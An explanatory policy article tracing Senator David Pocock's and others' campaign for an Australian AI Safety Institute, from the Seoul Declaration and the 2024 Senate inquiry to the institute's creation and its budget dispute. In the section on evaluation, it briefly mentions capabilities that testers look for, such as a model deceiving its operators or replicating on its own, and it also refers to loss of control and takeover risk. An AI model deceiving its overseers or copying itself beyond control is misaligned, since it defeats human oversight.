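# David Pocock's campaign for an Australian AI Safety Institute

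## What Australia signed in Seoul, and what an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and advises officials. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Australia announced its own on 25 November 2025. Researchers, advocacy groups and David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, had been asking for one since 2024. Much of their case rested on the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI that Australia, nine other countries and the European Union agreed to in May 2024. The campaigners argued that Australia had promised to create an institute and was the only signatory that had not done so. The declaration contains no such promise, and Germany and Italy had no institute either, but the complaint still has some merit.

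Pocock, a former captain of the national rugby union team, has been a senator since 2022. He belongs to no party and sits on the crossbench, the seats for senators outside both the government and the main opposition. He can question ministers in the chamber and at Senate estimates, the hearings at which senators examine ministers and officials about spending. He can also move motions, introduce bills, join committee inquiries and attach his own comments to their reports. He cannot make the government spend money, because the constitution bars the Senate from originating bills that appropriate funds and one senator cannot pass a bill alone. A bill needs 39 votes in a full Senate of 76. Until mid-2025 the governing Labor Party and the Greens together had fewer than that, so the government needed other crossbenchers to pass any bill the opposition voted against. After the 2025 election the two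 parties had 39 votes between them, so Pocock's vote mattered less.

### What an institute does

The British institute is the usual model. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The new name did not significantly alter its priorities, according to *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site.

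An AI safety institute first needs access to the models it tests. Its testers want that access before a model's public release, but the developer decides whether to grant it, so the arrangement depends on trust. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) cites recent reporting on the British institute as a sign that pre-release access may be hard to get.

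Once they have the model, the testers look for capabilities that could do serious damage. In Britain, these include capabilities that would help malicious actors or could lead to people losing control of a system, such as the ability to deceive its operators or replicate on its own. Asking a finished product dangerous questions is a weak test, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do without its safeguards. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, evaluators therefore often reduce the safeguards and give the system tools and open internet access. This can expose capabilities that ordinary testing would miss, but it can also let the test affect the real world.

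The testers then have to decide what to disclose and to whom. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold hazardous material, such as data on chemical or biological weapons or details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. The French institute makes a recommendation in the same paper that is relevant to the last step, advising government. It says evaluators with limited time and computing power should first establish which decision the test will inform, for whom, and what result would change it. In Germany, proposals for the new institute would have it produce regular assessments for all federal departments as well as technical evaluations.

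Britain spends far more on its institute than most countries that have one. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, put typical annual budgets at around $10 million in late 2024, with 20 to 30 staff at the more established institutes. The British institute then had about £50 million a year, and Pralle and colleagues put its annual funding in 2026 at £66 million.

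An AI safety institute that finds a dangerous capability can warn the developer and tell ministers, but it cannot demand documents, order changes or impose fines as a regulator can. CSIS found that, of the bodies then working together internationally, only the European Union's AI Office had a regulatory role. The separation is deliberate, because a company may give scientists an unreleased model that it would refuse to an authority that could use what it learned in an enforcement case. Pralle and colleagues raise this concern about Germany, where two agencies with enforcement powers are hosting the new institute in its first phase.

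CSIS likened the future role of AISIs to that of the American road safety agency that crash-tests cars and gives them star ratings. The comparison helps explain the institutes' testing work but is misleading about their power, because the road safety agency also sets binding standards and can order recalls.

Promoting AI use is separate from an AI safety institute's work. In Australia, the National AI Centre promotes it by giving businesses and the public practical guidance on adopting AI responsibly. Australia's AI Safety Institute says it analyses and tests new models and supports regulators, while the centre turns the institute's insights into guidance for businesses.

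### The three Seoul documents

The AI Seoul Summit, held on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three documents that people have since tended to conflate. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains all three.

Leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration on the first day. The participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In clause 4, the leaders support participants' "existing and ongoing efforts" to "create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", including "supervisory bodies", and "strive to promote cooperation on safety research".

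The Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration, has the same eleven signatories and covers the narrower subject of AI safety science. In it, the leaders "commend the collective work" of creating or expanding public bodies, including AISIs, and set out a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". A day later, 27 countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which covers innovation and inclusion as well as safety. The ministers wrote that they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets" through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions".

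The Declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. Clause 4 does not use the word "shall", and it sets no deadline, no minimum size or budget, and no procedure for checking what each signatory has done. Read strictly, it requires even less than its critics in Australia supposed, because the leaders support effort already under way, and Australia had announced no plan for an institute by May 2024. Even a government that wanted to show good faith could point to a research programme or some "other" institution. The word "our" in the Ministerial Statement comes closest to implying that every signatory has an institute, but the ministers included the alternative there too.

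The Australian government interpreted the documents in this limited way at the time. In its account of the summit, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) reported that Australia had agreed to all three documents and would join the international network, with the department coordinating, but did not mention building anything.

However, the campaigners' reading has support in Germany, which also signed the Seoul texts. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, treats the Declaration as a commitment to support the building of institutes, and wrote in June 2026 that the German government was only now planning to honour it. Pralle and colleagues likewise describe Germany's decision as implementing a commitment, which they trace to the Statement of Intent. A government that signed the texts but did not build an institute broke no rule, but its critics could fairly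 ask why it had not built one.

### Was Australia the only signatory without an institute?

An article in The Strategist on 8 April 2025 claimed that Australia was "the only signatory to the declaration that has yet to meet its commitments". According to the article, the commitment was to create an institute. This claim can be checked country by country.

Britain and the United States had institutes from the start, the American one inside the federal standards agency NIST. Japan and Singapore followed in early 2024. South Korea announced its own at the Seoul summit and placed it in a government-funded electronics research body. Canada promised C$50 million in April 2024 and, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, founded its institute that November. France was the latest, creating a national institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, little more than two months before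 the article came out. Two French public research bodies had already begun a joint programme on evaluating AI in May 2024. The European Union had its AI Office, which has regulatory powers and a safety unit.

That leaves Germany and Italy.

Germany had no institute in April 2025 or at the end of that year. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026) records that Antonio Krüger, the head of the country's main AI research centre, was still calling for one in early 2026. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, and it was formally announced on 31 August. It is to start as a "virtual" institution that borrows capacity from the cybersecurity office and the network regulator.

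The evidence on Italy is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Orrick's *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025) names two national authorities for AI: the digital agency AgID, which promotes innovation and accredits the bodies that check whether AI systems comply with the law, and the national cybersecurity authority, which inspects and sanctions. Italy therefore had a promoter and a regulator, and an AISI is meant to differ from both. Italy also has an institute named AI4I, but the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes it as dedicated to AI applied to industry. In September 2026, Tech Policy Press did not include Italy in its list of places with comparable safety institutes. That omission is indirect evidence, and a small evaluation team somewhere in the Italian state could have gone unnoticed, but nothing suggests that Italy had a national institute in 2025.

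So the claim was wrong as written. Its best defence is that the EU's AI Office covers Germany and Italy. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) names the office as one of three network members that ran cybersecurity evaluations of AI agents in 2025. But Germany and Italy signed the Declaration in their own names alongside the EU. France, also a member state, built its own institute, and Germany later concluded that it needed one too. And if the looser wording of clause 4 allows the EU's office to count in place of an Italian institute, then Australia's industry department, which was already representing the country in joint international work, has some claim to count as well.

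A narrower claim would have been accurate. Australia was the only signatory of the Declaration to join the international network and still have no institute or equivalent technical office by February 2025. That criticism is fair and slightly embarrassing, and a minister could not have rebutted it by citing Germany.

### The international network, and Australia's place in it

The network grew out of the Statement of Intent. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched it at the Seoul summit, when Germany and Italy were potential members. The membership list that the United States confirmed in September 2024 included Kenya but not Germany or Italy. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco that November, and the United States chaired the meeting.

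Australia could join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without having an institute because, under the network's 2024 mission statement, its members included both AISIs and "government mandated offices" that facilitate AI safety and evaluation. Australia joined as one of those offices. Just before the meeting, CSIS noted that neither Australia nor Kenya had clearly stated whether it would establish an institute.

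Members agreed to work on research, testing, guidance and wider participation. The most concrete part of this work has been the joint tests, which are mainly meant to improve testing methods. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that covered academic knowledge, multilingual ability and "closed-domain" hallucinations (roughly, errors about material the model has been given). One lesson, according to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024), was that small differences in method can change the results. This matters for any country that plans to rely on tests done elsewhere.

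A second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools. Singapore led its strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. Agents are hard to test because a check of the final answer can miss a risky step along the way. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives this difficulty as a reason for the exercise.

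Australia took part in both strands four months before it announced an institute. It also led the network's research agenda on managing the risks of AI-generated content, jointly with Canada. CSIRO, the national science agency, was putting A$2.2 million a year into research on that subject.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The same ten members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice.

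This record weakens one argument in The Strategist, that an institute would give Australia "a seat at the table", because Australia already had one. It did lack a dedicated testing staff inside government. For the July 2025 exercise, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) credits the technical contributions to CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and the AI institute at the University of New South Wales. Their help was enough for a shared exercise on methods. But a developer seems less likely to give an unreleased model to a department that would have to pass it on to four outside organisations, and a minister would probably struggle to get a quick answer from them about a model released that morning.

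## The call for an institute, from the 2024 Senate inquiry to late 2025

On 26 March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, the Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. Senators Tim Ayres of Labor, David Shoebridge of the Greens, and Pocock led the motion that created it, according to SmartCompany, a business news site. Ayres later became minister for industry and announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025.

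The committee mainly examined the uptake of AI, and safety was one topic among many. Its final report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), also covers bias, privacy, copyright, jobs, automated decisions by government, and the power and water that data centres use. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings between May and September 2024. Labor's Tony Sheldon chaired it, and Pocock was one of its six members.

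### The hearing of 16 August 2024

Greg Sadler was the main witness for an institute. He runs the charity Good Ancestors and speaks for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign of experts and citizens. More than 40 Australian AI experts had already called for an institute in a joint submission through the campaign. Sadler's charity had proposed three jobs for the institute, listed in its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*: evaluating advanced systems, driving research on their safety and working with similar bodies abroad.

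At the hearing, Sadler praised the government's existing National AI Centre, which helped businesses adopt AI, but said "you can see why they have that competing requirement with safety". He wanted a separate institute on the British model to deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. His argument is sound, since staff whose job is to raise adoption have a reason to play down a finding that would put customers off. But it doesn't settle how separate the new body has to be, because two offices in one department still answer to the same minister.

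Soroush Pour, chief executive of the start-up Harmony Intelligence, made a more urgent case. *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024), from Australians for AI Safety, quotes him as saying that the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety" and that an institute would also help create "a powerful new export industry". His company tests frontier models and works with developers and governments, so he knew the field and stood to gain from more spending on it.

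Lee Hickin, who led Microsoft's AI policy in Asia, told the senators that other countries were setting up institutes and that Australia had an opportunity to join them. He described their focus as "learning, development and skills", a much milder idea of an institute than Pour's. Support from a large AI company made the proposal look respectable, but Microsoft risked little by giving it, because an institute would have no legal power over the company.

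After hearing what Canada and Britain spent on their institutes, Pocock said, "That seems very doable to me". The two countries were spending very different amounts, so the remark did not commit him to a particular sum. He also complained that Ed Husic, then the industry minister, was creating temporary expert bodies and had taken no steps towards a lasting institute. Both remarks come from the campaign's press release, and the campaign chose remarks that suited it.

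The complaint about Husic was fair, with one qualification. In February 2024 he had announced a temporary AI Expert Group, due to finish that June. Its job was to advise on which uses of AI count as high-risk and what legal duties should apply to them, and it did not test models. But the 2024–25 budget provided for a permanent body to take over the group's role, though this too would advise rather than test. The largest AI item the Senate report lists from that budget was A$21.6 million to bring the National AI Centre into the industry department.

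The government later dropped the permanent advisory body too. Startup Daily, a technology news site, reported that the opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, called the decision "a kick in the teeth" for business. It also reported that Pocock raised concerns about AI at Senate estimates.

### Pocock's recommendation, and who else made it

The committee reported in November 2024. Pocock supported all its recommendations but thought some needed to go "further, faster", and added four of his own in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024). The third was that the government "fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget".

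He argued for it briefly, writing that the committee had heard "strong evidence" of the need for a centre, which would respond to safety concerns and keep Australia at the forefront of research. He then quoted Sadler on the competing requirement. He named no budget, functions or host department. He also did not mention the Seoul Declaration, so his one formal recommendation for an institute omits the campaign's best-known argument, that Australia had already promised one.

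His other three recommendations called for legislation. The first was to bring in mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in the next sitting period. The government had just finished consulting on these proposed legal duties, which included testing systems before and after release, being open about how they work, and making someone accountable for managing the risks.

The second recommendation was to ban AI in electoral matter before the next federal election. Tom Rogers, the former electoral commissioner, had told the committee that the use of deepfakes was accelerating, and that electoral law requires an advertisement to carry the proper authorisation but does not regulate its content. The fourth was for a copyright bill to clarify how the law applies to generative AI, and money for a copyright register and enforcement.

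The committee did not call for an institute in any of its own 13 recommendations. It mentioned the idea in one sentence at the end of a passage on auditing, where it noted support for "a body tasked with oversight of AI, such as an AI safety institute". It cited supporters from outside the safety movement as well, including the technology company Infosys and a national research centre on automated decision-making. In that sentence, the committee also conflated two proposals. Just before it, the committee had described a plan from the Kingston AI Group, a group of Australian AI professors, for an audit body that would hold companies to their claims about their products. A safety institute would instead test models and advise ministers, and the committee did not discuss which of the two Australia needed.

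The inquiry's first three recommendations instead called for a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk AI that would expressly list general-purpose models, such as large language models, as high-risk. Such a law would have bound developers, which an institute could not do.

In their *Dissenting report* (2024), the two Coalition members, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, said they would accept an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They argued that an Act would hurt productivity when productivity growth was already close to stagnant. They also opposed classing every use of AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk. But they called the government's "complete inaction" on AI policy "a disgrace". They made no recommendations, as the Australian Government (2026) pointed out in its response to the inquiry.

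Shoebridge, writing for the Australian Greens, made four recommendations, on a national AI strategy, unfair contracts in the creative industries, automated decisions, and the environmental effects of AI. Pocock was therefore the only committee member who formally recommended an institute.

The inquiry had also given Pocock a reason to want more than an institute. When the committee asked Amazon whether it trained its models on content from services such as Kindle and Audible, the company answered that "we don't disclose specific sources of our training data". Senators sent Google a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google replied that it used publicly available data and referred them to its privacy policy. An institute with no legal powers would have to ask companies like these for early access to unreleased models, which is more sensitive. Pocock criticised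 Google, Meta and Amazon by name near the start of his comments and put legislation first on his list.

Pocock's documented role between the Seoul summit and the announcement is fairly modest. He questioned witnesses and made the recommendation, but there is no record of a Senate motion for an institute. The press could easily have missed a speech or a question in the chamber, but the campaign readily quoted him in its publicity and would probably have mentioned a vote on the subject.

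### Objections and delay

Open opponents of an institute are hard to find. The closest to an opposing argument came from Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist of a machine-learning institute in Adelaide, who appeared before the committee in July 2024. In the University of Adelaide's *‘AI is the technology of our time’* (2024), he said Australia's "focus on risk instead of opportunity" had made the country slow to adopt AI and so slow to benefit from it. He wasn't talking about an institute, but anyone who agrees with him will want the government to put any additional money into adoption.

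Sadler answered that the government would miss its economic goals "unless it can satisfy Australians that it's working to make AI safe". In 2023, the industry department had similarly attributed Australia's relatively low adoption of AI partly to low public trust. Australians for AI Safety also cited Lowy Institute polling in which more than half of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

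This is the weaker half of the campaign's case, because the polls show that Australians were worried about AI but not that worry kept them from using it. In *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*, Kate Chaney (2025), an independent MP from Western Australia who also wanted an institute, cited research that 49% of Australian employees used AI at work and an estimate that 42% of small and medium businesses were using it or planning to. These figures suggest that worry was not holding back adoption, even without an institute.

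The economic estimates in the debate don't help much either. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) put the potential value of AI adoption to Australia at between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year by 2030, a range too wide to guide a decision about funding one small public body. McGrath and Reynolds cited a forecast of A$115 billion a year as a reason to keep compliance costs down, while Chaney cited the same forecast as part of the opportunity that safer AI would open up. The better argument for an institute is that a government should be able to find out what a new model can do.

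Any explanation of why the government waited is partly guesswork. Through most of 2024 it was working out which legal duties to impose and on whom, and ministers may have wanted to settle the law before designing a body to support it. The government was also planning its permanent advisory body. Neither was a good reason to delay testing, because an institute could have started work under any of the legal options being considered.

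### The 2025 election

The next federal budget, in March 2025, did not include an institute. On 24 March, with an election due by May, Australians for AI Safety published an open letter demanding an institute and an Australian AI Act. Experts and the public could sign the letter until election day. Its supporters argued that people fly because they trust the system that checks aircraft, and that Australians were hesitant about AI because it had no similar system.

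The campaign's best-known supporter was Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford who has written about existential risk. In EIN Presswire's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), he warned that Australia could end up with "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future". He argued that an institute would let Australia help guide the technology. Australia already belonged to the international network, so an institute would add influence only if its staff ran tests that other countries found useful.

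Sadler added that making formal commitments and not following through set "a dangerous precedent", which overstates what Australia signed. The campaign also cited a 2024 survey in which nine in ten Australians supported a new government body to regulate AI. This is strong evidence of demand for a regulator, so it supports the letter's call for an AI Act better than its call for an institute.

According to the same release, neither major party had taken a position on Pocock's recommendation during the inquiry. The campaign therefore launched a scorecard that compared parties' and candidates' policies on AI safety. Good Ancestors' *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* later reported that tens of thousands of people had used it. That is a respectable number for a specialist subject, though we can't tell from it whether anyone changed their vote.

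The letter called for both an institute and an AI Act. The Strategist argued on 8 April 2025 that the institute should come first. It said an Act had merit but might face "a rocky political path", because the American technology industry was already lobbying against it, while an institute would protect Australian interests immediately and without that risk. In March the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X, had complained to President Trump about Australia's plan to regulate high-risk models. It had also urged him to bring another Australian law, which presses platforms to pay news publishers, into the trade dispute between the two countries.

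The advice was politically shrewd because an institute places no duties on the technology companies and so avoids a fight with them. The drawback for the campaigners was that a government could follow the advice, present the institute as its answer on AI safety, and leave the Act alone.

The article also argued for an institute on security grounds. Australia relied on other countries for its technical knowledge of AI risks, and governments had used that kind of dependence as leverage in other areas of security. An institute would reduce this dependence but not end it, since Australian testers would still need developers abroad to give them access.

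### Chaney's paper and the announcement

Labor won the election in May, and Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister. Good Ancestors and its allies sent the new ministers another call for action, with a white paper on AI policy for 2025 to 2028. In November, Chaney published the most detailed public design for an institute that any Australian parliamentarian had yet offered.

She asked the government to establish an independent, well-resourced institute with a mandate to monitor risks, work with institutes and developers abroad, and support Australian regulators and policymakers. She called this a "no-regret" first step, meaning one worth taking however the technology turned out.

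The paper differs from the earlier proposals mainly in the harms it covers. Chaney wrote that institutes elsewhere tend to concentrate on unlikely catastrophes, such as an AI takeover or a new chemical weapon. She wanted an Australian institute to test for those, but also to track harms from tools already in use, including any part chatbots play in suicides. If the institute found that an AI tool for assessing bank loans was discriminating against applicants, for example, it would alert the regulator and help decide what to do.

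Chaney insisted that the institute should not become a regulator. Australia already had regulators for privacy, consumer protection and health, she argued, but many of them lacked the technical skill to deal with AI. This division of labour is reasonable for testing a shopping app on behalf of the consumer watchdog, which has its own legal powers. It works less well for another job on her list, investigating how a chatbot came to encourage someone to harm themselves. The evidence would be in the company's records, which an institute without legal powers could only request.

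She was less exact about money. Her paper describes the British institute's funding as the "gold standard", but neither it nor Pocock's recommendation a year earlier proposed a figure for Australia. That left the government to decide what "well-resourced" or "fund" meant. The paper also lists Germany among the countries that already had an institute, but Germany did not have one at the time.

On 25 November 2025 the government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, tasked it with evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting "timely actions to address potential risks". Chaney's paper came out the same month, probably too late to have much effect on the decision.

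Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) said the announcement fulfilled a promise Labor had made before the election, but that promise is hard to trace. Neither the campaign's release of 24 March nor The Strategist's article two weeks later mentions it. Labor could have made it in the last weeks before the vote, but Chaney, who had every reason to hold the government to such a promise, wrote in November only that it had "endorsed the importance" of such institutes. If Labor did make the promise, it had settled the question months before the announcement, and the pressure that mattered came before May.

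## The institute the government created, and the dispute over its size

When Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025, they said the government was keeping a promise it had made in Seoul. They did not mention an election promise. Charlton told reporters that the government had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute at the Seoul AI Summit". Ayres agreed that Australia had signed up to this in May 2024, according to the transcript of the press conference, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*.

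This was how campaigners read the Seoul Declaration, but its text does not say it. By late 2025 their reading had become convenient for ministers, who could present new spending as keeping a commitment. Their use of it is therefore poor evidence of why they acted, although it made the campaign's best-known argument the government's official reason.

The pre-election promise that Startup Daily reported is probably the Seoul commitment. A Labor government signed the Seoul texts before the 2025 election, and no separate pledge has come to light. On 30 April, three days before the vote, the campaign published its scorecard of party positions on an institute and an AI Act. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives both Labor and the Coalition question marks, and lists Pocock among the independents who backed both policies. The campaign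 would have had good reason to publicise Labor's support for an institute, and there was little time left for Labor to pledge one after the scorecard came out.

Late appeals can't explain the decision either. The engineering academy ATSE had recommended an institute only the week before, according to its *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025), but Ayres said officials had already spent several months on the design. My best guess is that the government acted because the proposal was cheap, business groups and unions both liked it, and the government needed something to offer on safety when it was about to give up the legal duties it had proposed in 2024.

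### An adviser inside the industry department

The institute operates from Ayres's department. Ayres and Charlton tasked it with assessing AI systems, publishing research, working with institutes abroad and advising the government on where laws needed updating. Ayres expected it to be running early in 2026. He would not name a budget before the mid-year budget update in December, but said the institute would be "funded to do its job properly".

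The ministers' release said the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". That sounds like enforcement, and Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, reported it that way. In *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute*, the union confederation ACTU said it expected the institute's guidance to ensure that developers obeyed the law and gave "full transparency" about how their technology worked. A week later the government explained that the institute would only advise the existing regulators, which would enforce the law.

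The unions called the institute "an important first step". The Coalition's Alex Hawke did not oppose it, but said it did not make up for "Labor's dithering" and warned that AI must not become a "trojan horse" for union interference in workplaces.

The campaigners were pleased but wary. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland said the institute needed a leader with a focus on frontier AI and credibility in Silicon Valley, because the leader would have to negotiate with companies for access. His colleague Alexander Saeri wanted the institute to have enough money for scarce specialists and computing power, and a mission limited to severe or catastrophic risks.

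This coverage does not mention Pocock. Information Age credits "some politicians" with years of advocacy but does not name them, and Sadler thanked the experts and citizens who signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs.

### A plan without mandatory guardrails

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, divides the institute's work into "upstream" risks and "downstream" harms. Upstream risks come from what a model can do and how its developer built and trained it, such as an ability to help design a pathogen. Downstream harms are the effects on people once someone uses the system, such as a discriminatory loan decision.

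The institute studies upstream risks directly, working with partners abroad. For downstream harms, it mainly collects and shares information so the regulators for each sector can act. Those regulators report gaps in the law to the institute.

The plan left out the mandatory guardrails. ABC News (2026) described the decision as a move away from a single AI Act, a central regulator and an expert advisory body. The plan relies on existing law, including consumer protection, privacy and online safety, with amendments where the government finds a gap. A Treasury review had found that Australians already had the same consumer protections for AI products as for other goods and services.

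Charlton defended this approach by arguing that any rules made now would "unquestionably be out of date" within a year, while an institute could keep learning. That is a good reason not to write technical thresholds into an Act, but a weaker objection to the guardrails, because general duties such as testing and accountability do not depend on a particular generation of models.

Existing regulators also know their sectors, which helps them deal with downstream harms. But the plan names no regulator with authority over how a developer builds or releases a general-purpose model, so a company could ignore the institute's warning about a dangerous capability that nobody had yet misused. The government later proposed an AI Safety Regulator to address this, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026).

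Rajesh Johnsam, a business lecturer at Flinders University, complained to the Science Media Centre that safety came last in the plan, as actions 7, 8 and 9. The order of the actions proves little, but dropping the guardrails was a real change of policy. It also left the campaigners with an institute but no Act, which was the risk in following The Strategist's advice.

### The reply to Pocock's recommendation

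The Australian Government responded to the 2024 Senate inquiry on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee reported. It grouped the recommendations by theme rather than accepting or rejecting each one. It listed Pocock's calls for guardrails and for a national AI safety centre among those that its passage on safety and regulation "addresses".

In practice, Pocock got the institute but not the guardrails. The government had funded the institute, though later than he had asked. In its response, the government repeated that existing laws would remain the foundation and added that the institute "will not be a regulator". It also committed the institute to "monitoring and testing frontier AI models for safety", a more definite description of its job than the ministers had given in November.

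Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, had made a submission to the inquiry. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he objected that the government had ignored both the misuse of highly capable models and the possibility that people could lose control of them. He is slightly unfair on misuse, because the government's response says AI will "almost certainly amplify" national security risks and mentions work on synthetic biology. He is right that it does not discuss loss of control.

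### Pocock and Ayres at Senate estimates

The institute missed its planned start in early 2026. Charlton announced in *Speech to AFR AI Summit* that it was "operational as of today", and Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* dates this to 2 June. That day, Pocock questioned Ayres about the institute at Senate estimates.

He first asked why the government had not announced who was running the institute, which Ayres had said would operate with "transparency". Kate Conroy had started in early May, but the public learned of it only when two unnamed sources told ABC News. The department then confirmed her appointment.

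Conroy is a philosopher and air force reservist who leads the Royal Australian Air Force's work on responsible AI. She helped introduce an AI system on its Poseidon patrol aircraft and co-wrote a framework for government use of AI that became the national standard in 2024. She knows government well, but with a background in ethics and military systems, she is not the frontier AI specialist with Silicon Valley connections whom Noetel had wanted.

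Conroy's formal title is general manager for AI governance. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026) places general managers below heads of division in its list of officials, which does not include her. It lists Lee Hickin, who had represented Microsoft at the 2024 inquiry, as head of the National AI Centre. The campaign's scorecard had asked for an "independent body", but the government created a team below the top levels of a department.

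Pocock's other question was about money. In *AI on a budget*, a report for the news agency AAP, Dudley-Nicholson quotes him as saying that the government was "really out of step with most Australians when it comes to AI". Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and that he did not doubt his department could give him "frank and fearless advice". He pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes are also part of departments, and said the Australian one would "get stronger and better over time".

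Ayres had a fair point about the host department, but the published budget gives less support to his prediction. The institute has A$29.9 million over four years, with A$3.5 million for 2025–26 and an average of about A$8.8 million a year for the next three. From 2029–30 it gets A$7.9 million a year, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. This departmental document puts the four-year total at A$29.8 million. Unless a later budget adds money, the institute's annual funding will fall by about a tenth in its fifth year.

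### Comparing the budgets

Dudley-Nicholson gives the British budget as $120 million a year and the Canadian one as $50 million over five years, without specifying the currencies. The British figure must be in Australian dollars, because it roughly matches the £66 million a year that Australians for AI Safety cite. The Canadian figure is probably the C$50 million that Canada promised in 2024, but the Canadian and Australian dollars are close enough in value that the choice of currency makes little difference.

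Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, adds Singapore, at around A$11 million a year. Dividing by approximate populations gives the following comparison:

| Country | Budget per year (A$ million) | Population (million) | Budget per resident (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 7.5 | 28 | 0.27 |
| Canada | 10 | 42 | 0.24 |
| Singapore | 11 | 6 | 1.80 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 70 | 1.70 |

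Britain spends 16 times as much as Australia in total and about six times as much per resident. Canada spends a third more in total but slightly less per resident, so Pocock's comparison with Canada is much weaker than his comparison with Britain.

Spending per resident is a reasonable guide to how much effort a country is making, but total spending is a better guide to what an institute can do, because testing a model costs the same however many people live in the country. The Australian institute's budget is about half the roughly US$10 million that CSIS considered typical in late 2024. If each employee costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, which is only an assumption, A$7.5 million would pay for 30 people and no computing power. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff.

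### The argument for A$100 million a year

Pocock did not name a sum in the exchange that AAP reported. Five weeks earlier, Kate Chaney had proposed spending up to A$100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), an article for the website Pearls and Irritations. That is about 13 times the current budget. It would be roughly A$3.60 per resident, twice the British rate.

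She argued that Britain's money had bought expertise, which had persuaded developers to give its institute early access to new models. Her example was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because of its dangers. The British institute had tested it, but Australia had not had the chance. She also appealed to people who worry about regulation, arguing that officials without technical advice might be too cautious and "inadvertently crush a huge industry".

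The Mythos example is good evidence that a government institute can get access to an important model. But A$100 million might not get Australia the same access, because Britain also had a two-year head start in building relationships with developers. Chaney also claims that testing and compliance businesses gather in countries with credible oversight, which may be true, but she gives no figures to support it.

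A more modest increase has better support. Good Ancestors surveyed experts about working at the institute, and Hollingworth, a technology journalist at Cyber Daily, reported that more than half would refuse a role if the institute had less than A$10 million a year. The charity was campaigning for a well-funded institute, and people do not always act as they tell a survey they will, but the actual budget is below that amount. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, greeted the November announcement with "Bravo!". By May, when he knew the budget, he said the "big challenge" would be to provide meaningful advice with so little money.

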